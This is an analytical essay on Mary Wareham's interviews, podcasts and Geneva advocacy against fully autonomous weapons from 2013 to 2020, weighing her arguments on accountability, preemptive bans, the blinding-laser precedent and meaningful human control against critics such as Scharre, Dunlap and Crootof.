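# Mary Wareham's talks and broadcast interviews against killer robots, 2013–2025

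## The campaign's beginnings and Wareham's 2014 interview on who answers for a machine's killing

Mary Wareham, a New Zealand disarmament campaigner, coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots from 2012 to 2021. The campaign is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets with no person in control. Wareham ran the campaign as an employee of Human Rights Watch, a New York organisation that investigates abuses by governments and armed groups, and kept speaking for the organisation on the subject after stepping down as coordinator. She made her case in podcasts, radio interviews, panel discussions and statements to diplomats at the UN in Geneva.

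She had already worked against two kinds of weapon that much of the world agreed to ban. As a student in Wellington she wrote her master's thesis on a ban on antipersonnel landmines. After a year as a researcher for the New Zealand parliament, she moved to Washington in 1996 to join the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. There she assisted Jody Williams in coordinating the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, according to her Human Rights Watch staff biography, *Mary Wareham*. States concluded the Mine Ban Treaty the following year. Wareham joined Human Rights Watch in 1998 and set up Landmine Monitor, a research project that checks whether governments keep to that treaty. From 2006 to 2008 she worked for Oxfam New Zealand, where she contributed to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. She was advocacy director of Human Rights Watch's arms division from 2012 to 2024 and then deputy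 director of its crisis, conflict and arms division. In July 2025 she was still posting on Bluesky as the organisation's arms director (Wareham 2025). In 2026 its website listed her as a former deputy director, so she had left by then.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and Jody Williams shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. *From landmines to killer robots* (2024), an Australian Broadcasting Corporation interview republished by NZCity, wrongly calls Wareham a co-laureate. It also describes her as still coordinating the killer robots campaign, three years after she had handed it over. Wareham herself told Victoria University of Wellington that she was at the ceremony in Oslo to see the landmine campaign and "my then boss, Jody Williams" receive the prize.

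### How the campaign started

In October 2012 Human Rights Watch invited a dozen activists from a handful of organisations to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence and robotics. They agreed to work for a preemptive ban, which states would adopt before the weapons were in use, and for the principle that humans must control the use of force. In *Passing the Baton*, written when she stepped down in March 2021, Wareham recalled that they had no money, staff or website, and that media pundits immediately derided the name. She also wrote that government officials and serving officers asked where the campaign had been all this time. Because this is a founder's recollection in a farewell essay, it may overstate both the mockery and the welcome.

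Some of the objections to the name were serious. Kobi Leins, who has written a book on new weapons and international law, told the Australian interviewer that "killer robots" makes people imagine machines with minds and draws attention away from how the technology works. Wareham defended the name as a conversation starter.

Human Rights Watch first made its case against killer robots in *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report published on 19 November 2012. In the press release, carried by Common Dreams (2012), Steve Goose, the director of the organization's arms division, said that giving machines the power to decide who dies on the battlefield "would take technology too far". The release also contained the argument Wareham would make in 2014, that if nobody answers for the harm these weapons do, the law loses some of its power to deter further violations.

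The coalition launched publicly in London in April 2013, and Wareham's early broadcasts on record are on New Zealand radio. In RNZ's *Ideas for 2 December 2012* (2012) she talked about persuading governments to give up weapons they already own, while Bonnie Docherty gave a separate interview about her report *Losing Humanity*. On 27 April 2013, days after the launch, Wareham appeared from 8.15 to 8.30 on *Saturday Morning with Kim Hill* (2013), which billed her as the campaign's "interim global coordinator". She spoke from Geneva in another RNZ programme, dated 18 May 2014, which survives as the audio page *Mary Wareham* (2014).

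### The Geneva forum and its vocabulary

Wareham was in Geneva for a meeting under the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. States add rules on particular weapons to the treaty as protocols. They decide by consensus, without a vote, so in practice a single objecting state can block a decision. The journalist Sarah Topol sat through a CCW meeting with Wareham for her BuzzFeed profile, *How To Save Mankind From The New Breed Of Killer Robots* (2016). Topol counted 121 member countries and noted that they had last agreed to ban a weapon in 1995. The consensus rule has so far favoured the states that want no treaty on autonomous weapons. Overton (2026), in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*, counted 13 years of UN talks without binding rules.

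The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that governments have never agreed on a definition of the weapons they are discussing. The campaign defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. The popular name is "killer robot", while diplomats use "lethal autonomous weapons system". The campaign wants people to keep performing the weapon's two critical functions, selecting a target and using force against it. It does not object to an aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself, as long as a person still performs those two functions.

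People usually describe the degree of human involvement in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person decides on each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine can attack unprompted, but a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine can attack without a person's decision or supervision. Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to mean substantive human control over the use of force, as opposed to pressing a button when a machine prompts it.

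### The interview on *Unauthorized Disclosure*

The May 2014 meeting was the first that governments had held on the subject at the UN, and Wareham discussed it that week with Rania Khalek and Kevin Gosztola, the hosts of the podcast *Unauthorized Disclosure*. Khalek published a partial transcript. Eighty-seven countries attended the four days of talks, along with the Red Cross, UN agencies and campaigners, including Wareham, who delivered statements. She said the governments reached no conclusions because "it was not that kind of a meeting" and would decide at the end of the year whether to continue. She was surprised that they were talking at all. In November 2013, seven months after the campaign's launch, CCW members had agreed to take up the subject.

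Khalek asked why it is a problem to let computers make the decision to kill. Wareham started with armed drones, which her listeners knew. A drone has no pilot on board, but a crew, perhaps at a base in Nevada, watches the camera footage and judges whether a target is legitimate before someone fires. It is a remote weapon with a human in the loop. The campaign worries about weapons without that human, where the system determines both what to target and when to shoot.

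Wareham said that no such weapon "really" existed yet, but that there were "precursors". She named the British Taranis, a Samsung sentry gun on the border between the two Koreas, and the X-47B, a large experimental aircraft on which the United States was spending heavily.

These examples do not support her case equally well. The two aircraft's new feature was autonomous flight. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report on accountability written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, describes the X-47B as able to take off from and land on a carrier, and Taranis as able to fly between continents. Neither ability is a critical function, so the aircraft are evidence only of a trend.

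The sentry gun is a more relevant example, though Wareham's label for it was slightly off. She called it a human-on-the-loop weapon, but explained that when it senses movement it signals its base, where an operator looks and decides whether to fire. By the usual definitions, that is a human in the loop. Her words "at the moment" may explain the label, since she evidently thought the arrangement could change. Topol later reported that South Korea insisted a person was behind every shot, while many reports said the gun also had an automatic mode. If those reports are right, changing a setting can move the same gun from one category to another, and an outside observer could not tell which mode it was in.

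Her list omits Israel's Harpy, which is harder to reconcile with her position. The Harpy flies into an area, searches for enemy radars and dives into one. Topol described it as fully autonomous, and it was in service well before 2014. Many countries also had defensive systems that could shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a person. Campaign members told Topol that they objected to offensive weapons, not defensive ones, partly because offensive weapons may target people. Topol found the line murky. She also thought the word "precursor" was deliberately vague, because countries like the United States would not have joined the talks if their existing arsenals were up for discussion. Excluding those arsenals was probably a sensible concession to get talks started, but it meant that the statement "these weapons do not exist yet" depended on leaving out some that did.

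### What she made of the Pentagon's directive

Gosztola asked about the American position. On 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, the Pentagon had issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons. Wareham acknowledged that people interpreted it differently. She read it as committing the United States to "appropriate human oversight" of such weapons for the life of the policy, which she put at five to ten years. She was also struck by an annex on what can go wrong, including hacking, spoofing and jamming.

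Her reading was generous, since the Pentagon required only that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Topol pointed out, it never defined how much judgment is appropriate or at which stage of an operation. An official quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) said more bluntly that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. Wareham had not claimed that it did, but a listener could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the Pentagon had promised to keep a person in charge of every attack.

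Her guess about the policy's lifespan was nearly exact. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text on 25 January 2023. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 may bring a bigger change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, to keep pace with AI. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about the risks of a rapid rewrite, and asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force.

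Wareham also told the podcast that the American delegation had made "a fairly positive contribution" in Geneva and was willing to continue. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, told the Arms Control Association that there had been much interest in keeping meaningful human control over each attack, and Goose took this as a step towards new rules. The Americans were willing to talk but had not agreed on a goal for the talks, and a US official answered that it was "premature to consider where the discussions may be leading".

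### Life and dignity

Human Rights Watch had just published *Shaking the Foundations*, a report on killer robots and human rights law. Khalek introduced Wareham as its co-author, although Human Rights Watch does not list it among her reports. Asked about the report, Wareham made two arguments that are easy to confuse.

One argument concerns the right to life, which she called a prerequisite for all other rights. Machines lack human judgment and compassion and cannot identify with a human being, so they could kill people arbitrarily, in war or in policing. *Mind the Gap* sets out the legal reasoning. Under human rights law, lethal force is lawful only where it is necessary to protect life, is a last resort, and is proportionate to the threat. All three conditions require assessing the particular situation, and no programmer can foresee every situation. The argument depends on a prediction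 about what machines will be able to do. Human Rights Watch based that prediction partly on the view of many roboticists that machines were highly unlikely to have the necessary qualities "in the foreseeable future". Better machines would weaken the argument.

According to the argument from dignity, a machine that never hit the wrong person would still wrong the people it killed, because it could not grasp what a life is worth. Wareham asked the hosts whether we want to allow a machine to take a life at all, "on the battlefield or off the battlefield". Ten years later she was still making the point, telling the Australian interviewer that inanimate machines "cannot comprehend the value of human life". A shell or a bomb cannot comprehend it either, so the argument has to be about who makes the decision. The person who fires a shell could have understood what they were doing, but the campaign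 says that when an autonomous weapon kills someone, there may be nobody who decided on that particular death.

### Who is responsible?

When Khalek raised the difficulty of saying who should answer for a death that nobody decided on, Wareham again began with drones. Human Rights Watch was still struggling to find out who was responsible for civilians killed in American drone strikes, because of the secrecy, the CIA's involvement and the unclear rules about who counts as a target. With those problems applied to autonomous weapons, she said, "we don't hold out a lot of hope for accountability at the moment". Removing the person adds a further problem. She asked, "Is the sergeant still responsible for the device?", or whether responsibility would lie with the manufacturer, under product liability, or the programmer. She said the matter was "not really resolved yet". She hoped the question would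 not arise if the campaign won its ban, since nobody would be using the weapons.

Eleven months after the podcast, Human Rights Watch developed these questions into an argument in *Mind the Gap*, which considers in turn each party that might be held responsible.

The machine itself cannot be guilty. It has no intentions, international courts try only natural persons, and punishment would neither deter it nor mean anything to it.

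Wareham's sergeant, or whichever operator or commander sent the weapon out, is directly guilty only if he meant to use it to commit a crime. Otherwise a prosecutor would have to turn to command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine fits badly because it requires the subordinate to have committed a crime, and a machine with no mental state cannot commit one. Even if a court waived that requirement, the commander might have been unable to foresee the particular act, or to stop it once communications failed or the machine moved too fast.

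Programmers and manufacturers would usually escape criminal punishment too, because they would not have intended the killing and often could not have foreseen it. Victims might still sue for damages, and Human Rights Watch examined that option under United States law because it is friendly to people who sue. But the US military is immune from suits over its combat activities in wartime and over acts in foreign countries. Its contractors are immune if they built what the government specified and did not deliberately mislead it. A victim who overcame these immunities would still have to prove that very complex software was defective, even though the weapon might have worked as intended. Compensation without proof of fault would get money to victims, but Human Rights Watch did not count that as accountability because nobody would be condemned.

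The most direct reply came from Dunlap (2016), in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, subtitled "Much Ado About Nothing?". Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general who teaches law at Duke University, objected to the claim that neither criminal nor civil law "guarantees" adequate accountability. He answered that nobody can guarantee it for any weapon. He thought the law need only provide the tools to hold people to account when appropriate, and that it does, because autonomous weapons are subject to the same law of war as all other weapons. He preferred developing norms for controlling them to trying to ban them. On this approach, Wareham's sergeant is accountable for his decision to launch, much as a gunner is for firing a shell, and the state that armed him is responsible for what he does. In 2019, governments in the UN expert group on these weapons affirmed a similar guiding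 principle, that humans are accountable for developing, deploying and using them. Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, argues that this principle still needs a mechanism to make it work.

Human Rights Watch had anticipated much of this. It granted that a court could convict an operator or programmer if prosecutors could prove criminal intent, but it was concerned about the many foreseeable cases in which no one had such intent. It cited cluster munitions as a reason to ban the weapons instead of regulating them. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that an army could lawfully drop them on a lone military target in an empty desert, but armies with generally good records then used them widely in populated areas.

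Human Rights Watch seems to be right on the narrow legal point. Crootof (2016) reached the same conclusion in *War torts*, independently of any campaign. She argued that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations that no human intended or recklessly risked, and that war crimes law requires intent or recklessness. But she added that nobody *should* face criminal punishment in such a case, and proposed making states liable for the damage. So one can accept that the gap exists and still prefer a remedy other than a ban. Dunlap's point about guarantees also has some force, and Wareham's own example supports it. In a drone strike a person picks the target and fires, and she still saw little accountability. Autonomy would make that worse, but banning it would not reduce the secrecy around drone strikes.

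### At work in Geneva

In these years Wareham spent more of her effort keeping the debate going than arguing such points herself. When Topol watched her at the third CCW meeting, in April 2016, the coalition had grown to 61 organisations, 12 of which had delegations there. Wareham ran the morning strategy sessions, wrote the memos, got people to the right rooms, dealt with the press and tweeted from the campaign's account. Afterwards she wrote up what each government had said in *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016), as she had for the previous meeting in an earlier *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015). She was careful about her tone, as half the diplomats in the room followed the campaign's account. During one exasperating session she stopped tweeting because, she told Topol, "I didn't want to get too rude or angry."

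She also kept what campaigners called "The List" of countries that had publicly backed a ban. Algeria and Costa Rica joined it that week, alongside Pakistan, Egypt, Cuba, Ghana, the Holy See and others. Topol remarked that these states probably could not build the weapons anyway. Israel openly intended to move to full autonomy, Russia and China had shown little interest in a ban, and any of the three could block a ban in the CCW. The campaign was already threatening to take the matter to another forum if CCW members would not agree to the next stage, a formal group of governmental experts.

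## The 2018 podcast and Munich panel: the case for banning a weapon before it exists

By 2018 the campaign had the formal group of governmental experts it had pressed for in Geneva, but the group had no mandate to negotiate. The campaign's list of countries backing a ban grew from 22 in February to 26 in July. Wareham argued for a treaty that year on a panel in Munich and in *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), a Future of Life Institute podcast released on 31 July.

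### A general, a president and a robot in Munich

On 15 February 2018 Wareham joined the public panel on artificial intelligence and war at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of several hundred politicians, officials and business leaders. She spoke alongside Lieutenant General Ludwig Leinhos, head of Germany's cyber command, the former NATO secretary-general Anders Fogh Rasmussen, and Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, in a discussion moderated by David Sanger of *The New York Times*. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Munich Security Conference* (2018), which links to a video of the event, Wareham objected to machines killing people in policing and border control as well as on the battlefield. Rasmussen supported a ban and warned of swarms of robots attacking a country.

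Leinhos said that Germany had "no intention of procuring" fully autonomous weapons. Some people took this as official support for a ban, but Wareham would not list Germany as a supporter. Wareham (2018) wrote afterwards that such a statement was "not the same as committing to and actively working toward" a treaty, and that it was unclear what Germany or Britain meant by a fully autonomous weapon. She was right to be strict, because a government gives up very little by renouncing a weapon that is still far off. Britain had defined the weapon as one able to understand a commander's intent, which Richard Moyes described on the podcast as almost human-like intelligence.

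She was less critical of a proposal much broader than anything the campaign has ever asked for. Kaljulaid told a later Munich panel that the UN General Assembly should vote on "banning artificial intelligence for military purposes", and Wareham wrote that such proposals had merit and could spur action.

A humanoid show robot called Sophia opened the event with scripted answers. In *Is influence of artificial intelligence on modern security far greater than we think?*, Müller found this a spectacular start, although she worked for one of the campaign's member organisations. Wareham reluctantly shared the stage with the robot, which assured her that it was "not a killer robot". The campaign had avoided showing the weapons in human form so that people would not confuse them with science fiction.

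### Docherty's argument for a ban over regulation

On the podcast, Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute interviewed Wareham together with Bonnie Docherty, who had done most of Human Rights Watch's research and writing on killer robots. Conn asked why they wanted a ban when other options existed, and Docherty answered.

Regulation would let armies own the weapon and use it in some circumstances. Docherty said the weapon would then inevitably reach dictators and rogue actors, and that people who favour regulation assume every user will follow the rules. She wanted a ban before the weapon existed because governments rarely give up a weapon they already have. A ban would also stigmatise the weapon, which can influence even countries that never join the treaty.

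A dictator who ignores a regulation can also ignore a ban, so Wareham's argument depends on a ban leaving fewer of the weapons to acquire. Another guest, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on policy for autonomous weapons, was sceptical that a ban was feasible. But he agreed with the campaigners that a partial rule suggested by some lawyers, allowing the weapons only outside populated areas, was unlikely to hold in combat. He recalled that early in the Second World War, both Germany and Britain tried to refrain from bombing cities, until a German crew strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Churchill retaliated against Berlin, and Hitler announced the Blitz.

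Docherty answered people who would rather wait and see how the technology develops by citing the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty should not prevent action where there is a significant risk of public harm. That is a fair answer to the claim that nobody can act yet, but it doesn't settle which action to take. It is also less help against someone who thinks the weapons might spare civilians, since a ban would then carry a risk too. Wareham addressed that possibility in January 2019 on a panel for the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Security and Silicon Valley*, again chaired by Sanger. She said she had spent 20 years hearing about "the high-tech fix". The American answer to landmines was a mine that destroys itself, and the answer to cluster bombs was a better type with sensors. Her experience is a reason to distrust such promises, though it can't show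 that autonomous weapons would fail to spare civilians.

### Wareham's two versions of the demand

Wareham told Conn that the campaign's goal could be stated negatively, as a preemptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, or positively, as retaining meaningful human control over the use of force. Only 26 countries supported the ban, but virtually every government that had spoken acknowledged the need for some form of human control, and she saw "convergence" on that point.

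She went on to explain that some of that convergence was superficial. For some states, human control meant good programming, nice design or a legal review of the weapon before anyone deployed it. By that standard, a machine that picks its own targets is under human control because a person wrote the software. She therefore returned to the demand for human control over the critical functions of selecting a target and firing on it. The Red Cross had proposed the term "critical functions", and she said the campaign had already been focusing on them without using that name. She also limited the subject to weapons that physically kill people, leaving out cyber operations.

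Scharre had tried to write rules of this kind at the Pentagon and described where they get difficult. If a person sees a tank and launches a missile that searches a small area for a minute, finds the tank and hits it, the person has chosen the target, even though the missile's sensor located it. If the same missile can search for eight hours over 1,000 kilometres, the person no longer knows what it will hit. Human control is lost somewhere between these two cases, and the right limit for tanks in a city differs from the limit for ships at sea. This is a problem for both of Wareham's versions, because a ban on weapons without human control would have to draw the same line.

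Still, a positive requirement of human control has an advantage when the technology keeps changing, because it doesn't depend on guessing what the machine will look like. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, found that states which regulate new weapons in advance tend to guess wrong about the details. In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned projectiles filled with gas, and Germany later released gas from canisters. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and a leading member of the campaign, said in a Scientific American podcast that also featured Wareham that the campaign was lobbying for "a more general requirement" rather than a complete ban on a specific technical capability.

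Wareham gave two reasons for drawing the line. The first was that permitting a machine to take human life was "abhorrent", a moral line that the campaign's religious leaders and Nobel laureates did not want anyone to cross. She gave the second when Conn asked whether the talks were slow. "Look at nuclear weapons," Wareham said. She did not want to be negotiating "a non-proliferation treaty in 20 years time" between the few countries that had autonomous weapons and all the others.

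The nuclear comparison may understate Wareham's worry. A few states could keep nuclear weapons largely to themselves because the materials and facilities are hard to get. Scharre and Lamberth expect attempts to restrict AI to be less successful, since civilian industry develops it and many actors can obtain it. Wareham asked what armed groups would do with these weapons. If the weapons spread that easily, in 20 years there might no longer be a small group of states to negotiate with.

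### Five weeks of talks and a forecast

States had met five times on the subject since May 2014, for up to a week each time. Wareham counted about five weeks of talks in four years, and Scharre, who was also frustrated by the pace, counted five or six. Eighty-five countries had spoken, most of them briefly, and she thought a majority wanted to move towards negotiating new law. Israel, Russia and the United States said it was too early to decide where the talks should lead. Wareham said no government was telling the diplomats "we want these things", and only Israel and the United States wanted to discuss the weapons' possible benefits.

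Wareham told Conn that nobody could put a date on a treaty, but that if states agreed on a negotiating mandate at the end of 2018, "they could negotiate the treaty next year." She thought getting governments to want new law would take longer than writing the text, and that negotiations lasting more than a year or two risked becoming another round of inconclusive talks.

*Precedent for Preemption* (2015), a Human Rights Watch memorandum to the Geneva delegates, had already proposed a similar timetable, with a mandate in December 2016 and a new protocol within one or two years. By the time of the podcast, the starting date had slipped by two years. The forecast also left out the problem of the forum's consensus rule, which allows a state to block the text even after it has let negotiations begin. States gave no such mandate in 2018. At their August meeting, as Wareham told the Council on Foreign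 Relations audience, they negotiated non-binding principles instead.

### China's asterisk

In April 2018 China's delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons, but stressed that the ban would cover only their use, leaving states free to develop and produce them. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher at the talks, told the podcast that everyone was pretty surprised. The campaign added China to the list with an asterisk beside its name, the first state to have one.

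Wareham thought the real news was that China had split the five permanent members of the UN Security Council by saying that existing law was insufficient. The United States and Russia thought it too early to choose an outcome, Britain seemed content with things as they were, and France wanted a political declaration with no legal force.

There were good reasons to doubt China's offer. Elsa Kania pointed out in CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the day of the announcement. China had also proposed a definition with five essential features, which *China's Position on Autonomous Weapons* sets out. One is that the device kills regardless of conditions or targets. Another is that nobody can terminate it once it is running, which, read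 literally, excludes any weapon with an off switch from the ban. This definition weakens China's offer more than limiting the ban to use does, but the campaign's asterisk marked only that limit.

A ban on use can work even where armies keep the weapon. Scharre's example was mustard gas. The European powers held tens of thousands of tons of it during the Second World War but did not use it against each other on the battlefield, because each feared retaliation. But everyone can tell when an army has used gas, while an army attacked by a drone may not be able to tell whether a person chose the target.

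Two years later Wareham was still ambivalent about China. She told Collective 20, a group of writers, that China's call for a treaty was "a lot more" than other Security Council members had done, and that it "really freaked everyone out" because China now had a goal and they did not. She thought China was filling a leadership gap left by the United States and Russia, which were not taking part seriously, and siding with the majority, since most developing countries opposed the weapons. But she also asked "how sincere is any of this", and whether China would really join negotiations on a preemptive ban. Kania (2020) reported in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that China's armed forces and defence industry were meanwhile investing heavily in robotics and swarming.

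### Does the ban on blinding lasers carry over?

When Conn asked for an example of states banning a weapon before anyone suffered from it, Docherty named blinding lasers, an example China had also used. In October 1995 members of the Convention on Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol against lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Docherty called this "an excellent model" because states had acted in advance, in the same forum, out of concern about ethics and an arms race, and had done so without harming civilian uses of lasers.

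The history partly supports this argument. The United States had invested in blinding lasers, but according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995), it reversed a 22-year-old policy to join 43 other nations in approving the protocol. Fear of proliferation helped bring about the ban. The Red Cross warned that the lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and experts it convened in 1991 thought that rich countries would have them to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Militaries came to believe they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did. That reasoning could also apply to cheap autonomous weapons.

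The trouble with this precedent is that armies gave up little. Human Rights Watch itself had concluded in 1995, from interviews with people deeply involved in the American programmes, that the military usefulness of blinding lasers was "very limited". Armies could keep lasers for aiming and measuring distance, as well as "dazzlers", which blind a person temporarily and serve much the same purpose in a fight. The protocol does not prohibit burning people to death with a laser, an anomaly that a contributor to Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* used to question bans on specific technologies.

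Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, systematically compared blinding lasers with autonomous weapons a few weeks after Human Rights Watch published its memorandum. She listed 12 conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed, drawn from her own historical study and a similar one by Sean Watts. Among them are that the weapon is ineffective, that something else can do its job, that armies have not yet adopted it, that the ban is narrow and that others can detect violations. Blinding lasers met many of the conditions. She found that only one, the engagement of civil society, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. These weapons can react faster than any person and go where no person would survive, so an army that gives them up has no substitute, whereas armies that gave up blinding lasers could still use dazzlers.

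Human Rights Watch's memorandum had acknowledged that autonomous weapons might transform warfare, whereas blinding lasers would not have, and concluded that this made a ban more pressing. Crootof replied that Human Rights Watch had not asked how this difference affects states' willingness to give the weapon up. Her argument is stronger, because although a weapon's danger is a reason to want a ban, armies also have a reason to refuse one if the danger comes from the weapon's power. The laser protocol shows that states can ban a weapon in advance, but it is poor evidence that they will ban a valuable one. It is also weak evidence that stigma restrains states outside the treaty, since they may have avoided blinding lasers because they had little use for them.

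Crootof also denied that the ban would be preemptive, because she counted some weapons already in service as autonomous. A decade later, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) also counted existing weapons as autonomous, including anti-radar missiles, point-defence systems and many loitering munitions. Wareham's own use of "preemptive" varied. She told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that "preemptive means future weapons systems, not the current ones today". In 2020 she told Collective 20 that the campaign was targeting systems like Israel's Harpy, which had been on sale for years, but not missile defences such as Iron Dome. By then the campaign was partly asking states to give up weapons they already had, which Docherty had called the hard case.

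### Scharre's doubts and the campaign's reply

Scharre did not think that weapons with no human control over targeting would improve war, but he doubted the campaign's method. He told Conn that bans tend to last when the line is simple, when the weapon's perceived horror outweighs its military value, and when few countries have to agree. He called the campaign's approach the "current playbook", in which civil society presses governments to ban a weapon on humanitarian grounds. It had worked for landmines and cluster munitions, which were maiming and killing people every day, but the harm from autonomous weapons was still hypothetical and sounded to many people like science fiction. Great powers had driven most earlier bans out of concern for their own security. Scharre would have opened the talks by asking what role people should play in decisions to kill and left the question of a treaty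 for later, because many countries had firmly opposed a ban before they knew what it would cover.

Conn raised the point about motives with the two campaigners. Docherty agreed that security concerns had driven some treaties, such as the ban on chemical weapons, but said that a treaty can rest on both kinds of concern and that both applied here. Wareham said governments rarely debated the ethics of a weapon in advance, whereas campaigners normally deal with the aftermath. She also described "a North-South divide" between military powers with money to invest in autonomy and the vast majority of countries, which asked what the point was.

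Docherty's answer is sound but limited. She had just said that civil society's main concern was humanitarian, and Scharre's complaint was that this concern does not move the major powers. The divide Wareham described seems to support him, since the countries asking for a ban were mostly not the ones building the weapons. The campaign's best argument for persuading those powers was probably the one from the laser talks, that their lead would be short and cheap copies would then be used against them.

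Another problem was verification, which Sanger raised at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said that nobody could verify how a rival was using these technologies. Wareham acknowledged the challenges but said "that's no reason for not attempting this", and pointed to the treaty against chemical weapons. That treaty has inspectors, but with AI, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, a smart bomb can look the same as a dumb one, and a state could update the software after the inspectors left. They don't think this rules out an agreement, and several arms treaties have worked without formal inspections because states could watch each other by other means. They suggest, among other options, banning something visible, such as all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Inspectors could check compliance with that rule, but it would also ban drones with a human operator, and Wareham had told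 the Council audience that banning armed drones was outside the campaign's scope.

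## The 2020 interviews: what human control requires and how to get a treaty

By August 2020 the campaign listed 30 countries that backed a ban, only four more than two years earlier. In Human Rights Watch's 55-page report *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), Wareham set out the positions of the 97 countries that had spoken about the weapons in a multilateral forum since 2013. Human Rights Watch (2020) noted in its press release of 10 August that a CCW meeting on the weapons had been due to open in Geneva that day but was postponed because of the pandemic.

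The vast majority of the 97 countries thought that a weapon's legality and acceptability depended on human control, decision-making or judgment, but only 30 had called for a ban. Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia and the Czech Republic objected to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines, yet Wareham recorded that none of them had supported a new ban treaty. Some of the 30 were doubtful supporters. Bolivia was on the list because of a single comment in April 2015, and China, which had called for a ban only on the weapons' use, had not explicitly repeated that call since 2018. But the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 125 states, had several times called for a binding instrument with "prohibitions and regulations". More than 30 governments would therefore probably accept some kind of treaty, though probably fewer than 30 would work for one.

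Wareham gave two long interviews about the report and the campaign. John Rodsted interviewed her for *Stay in Command*, a podcast series from the Australian disarmament group SafeGround. The episode, *Mary Wareham on the Killer Robot Campaign* (2020), came out on 1 September. Brett Wilkins of Collective 20 conducted the other, a written interview. He and Wareham had both spoken earlier that year at an online event on surveillance and AI hosted by the nonprofit Ethics In Tech.

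### Three components of human control

When Rodsted asked her to explain meaningful human control, Wareham first said that the campaign prefers "control" to "judgment" or "intervention" because the other two words imply a weaker role for the person. The Pentagon's 2012 directive uses "judgment". In 2014 Wareham had read that directive as a commitment to human oversight, but she now told Collective 20 that it "curbs use but it green-lights development" and that she still had trouble interpreting it.

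She then broke control down into three sets of components, closely following the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020). That paper drew on the Campaign's *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

- The decision-making components concern the operator, who should understand the surroundings, how the weapon works and what it might identify as a target, and should have enough time to deliberate.
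- The technological components are features of the weapon. It should be predictable and reliable, pass relevant information to the operator, and allow a person to intervene after activating it.
- The operational components are limits on use. They cover the types of target, the size and nature of the area, how long the weapon operates, and how much time passes between a person's legal assessment and the strike.

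The campaign did not say how much of each was enough. It held that no single component amounts to meaningful control, but that each can add to it. Further study, it said, could show which ones a treaty should require. Wareham told Rodsted that there was no short answer because the acceptable level "requires a negotiation". That is reasonable before talks have begun, but it leaves the most difficult decisions to the diplomats. The campaign kept the same three headings in its 2021 guide for policymakers, *Stopping Killer Robots*.

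Americans for Responsible Innovation has since proposed a specific figure for one of these components, the time an operator has to think. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), the group wants Congress to enact a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, because an operator without a few seconds to think can become a rubber stamp. Five seconds might prevent a reflexive decision, but it is hardly enough to find out what surrounds a target, so an operator could have the required time and still lack the understanding on Wareham's list.

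### The Harpy, the sentry gun and the missile shield

Wareham did not apply this list to any particular weapon in either interview. Israel's radar-hunting Harpy is one possible example, though the answers would depend on the version and how an army used it.

The operator knows what the Harpy is designed to detect and can study the area for as long as he likes before launch. After launch, the weapon picks the radar, and he may not know that the enemy has moved that radar next to a clinic. Its sensor responds to radar signals, so the kind of target is fairly predictable, but not the particular radar. If the weapon sends nothing back and he cannot call it off, it fails to meet the requirements for both information and intervention. The army largely sets the operational limits. Ten minutes over a known air-defence battery leaves much more human control than several hours over a province, as with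 the tank-hunting missile that Scharre described in 2018.

So it is unclear whether the Harpy passes, and the treaty the campaign proposed in May 2020 would not have settled the question. The treaty would have created a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, and banned weapons that by their nature lack such control, for example because they are too complex for their users to understand. Other weapons that select and attack targets would have remained legal under conditions such as limits on time and area. An army could argue that a Harpy on a short flight over a small area met those conditions. Yet Wareham told Collective 20 that the Harpy was among the systems the campaign was "going after".

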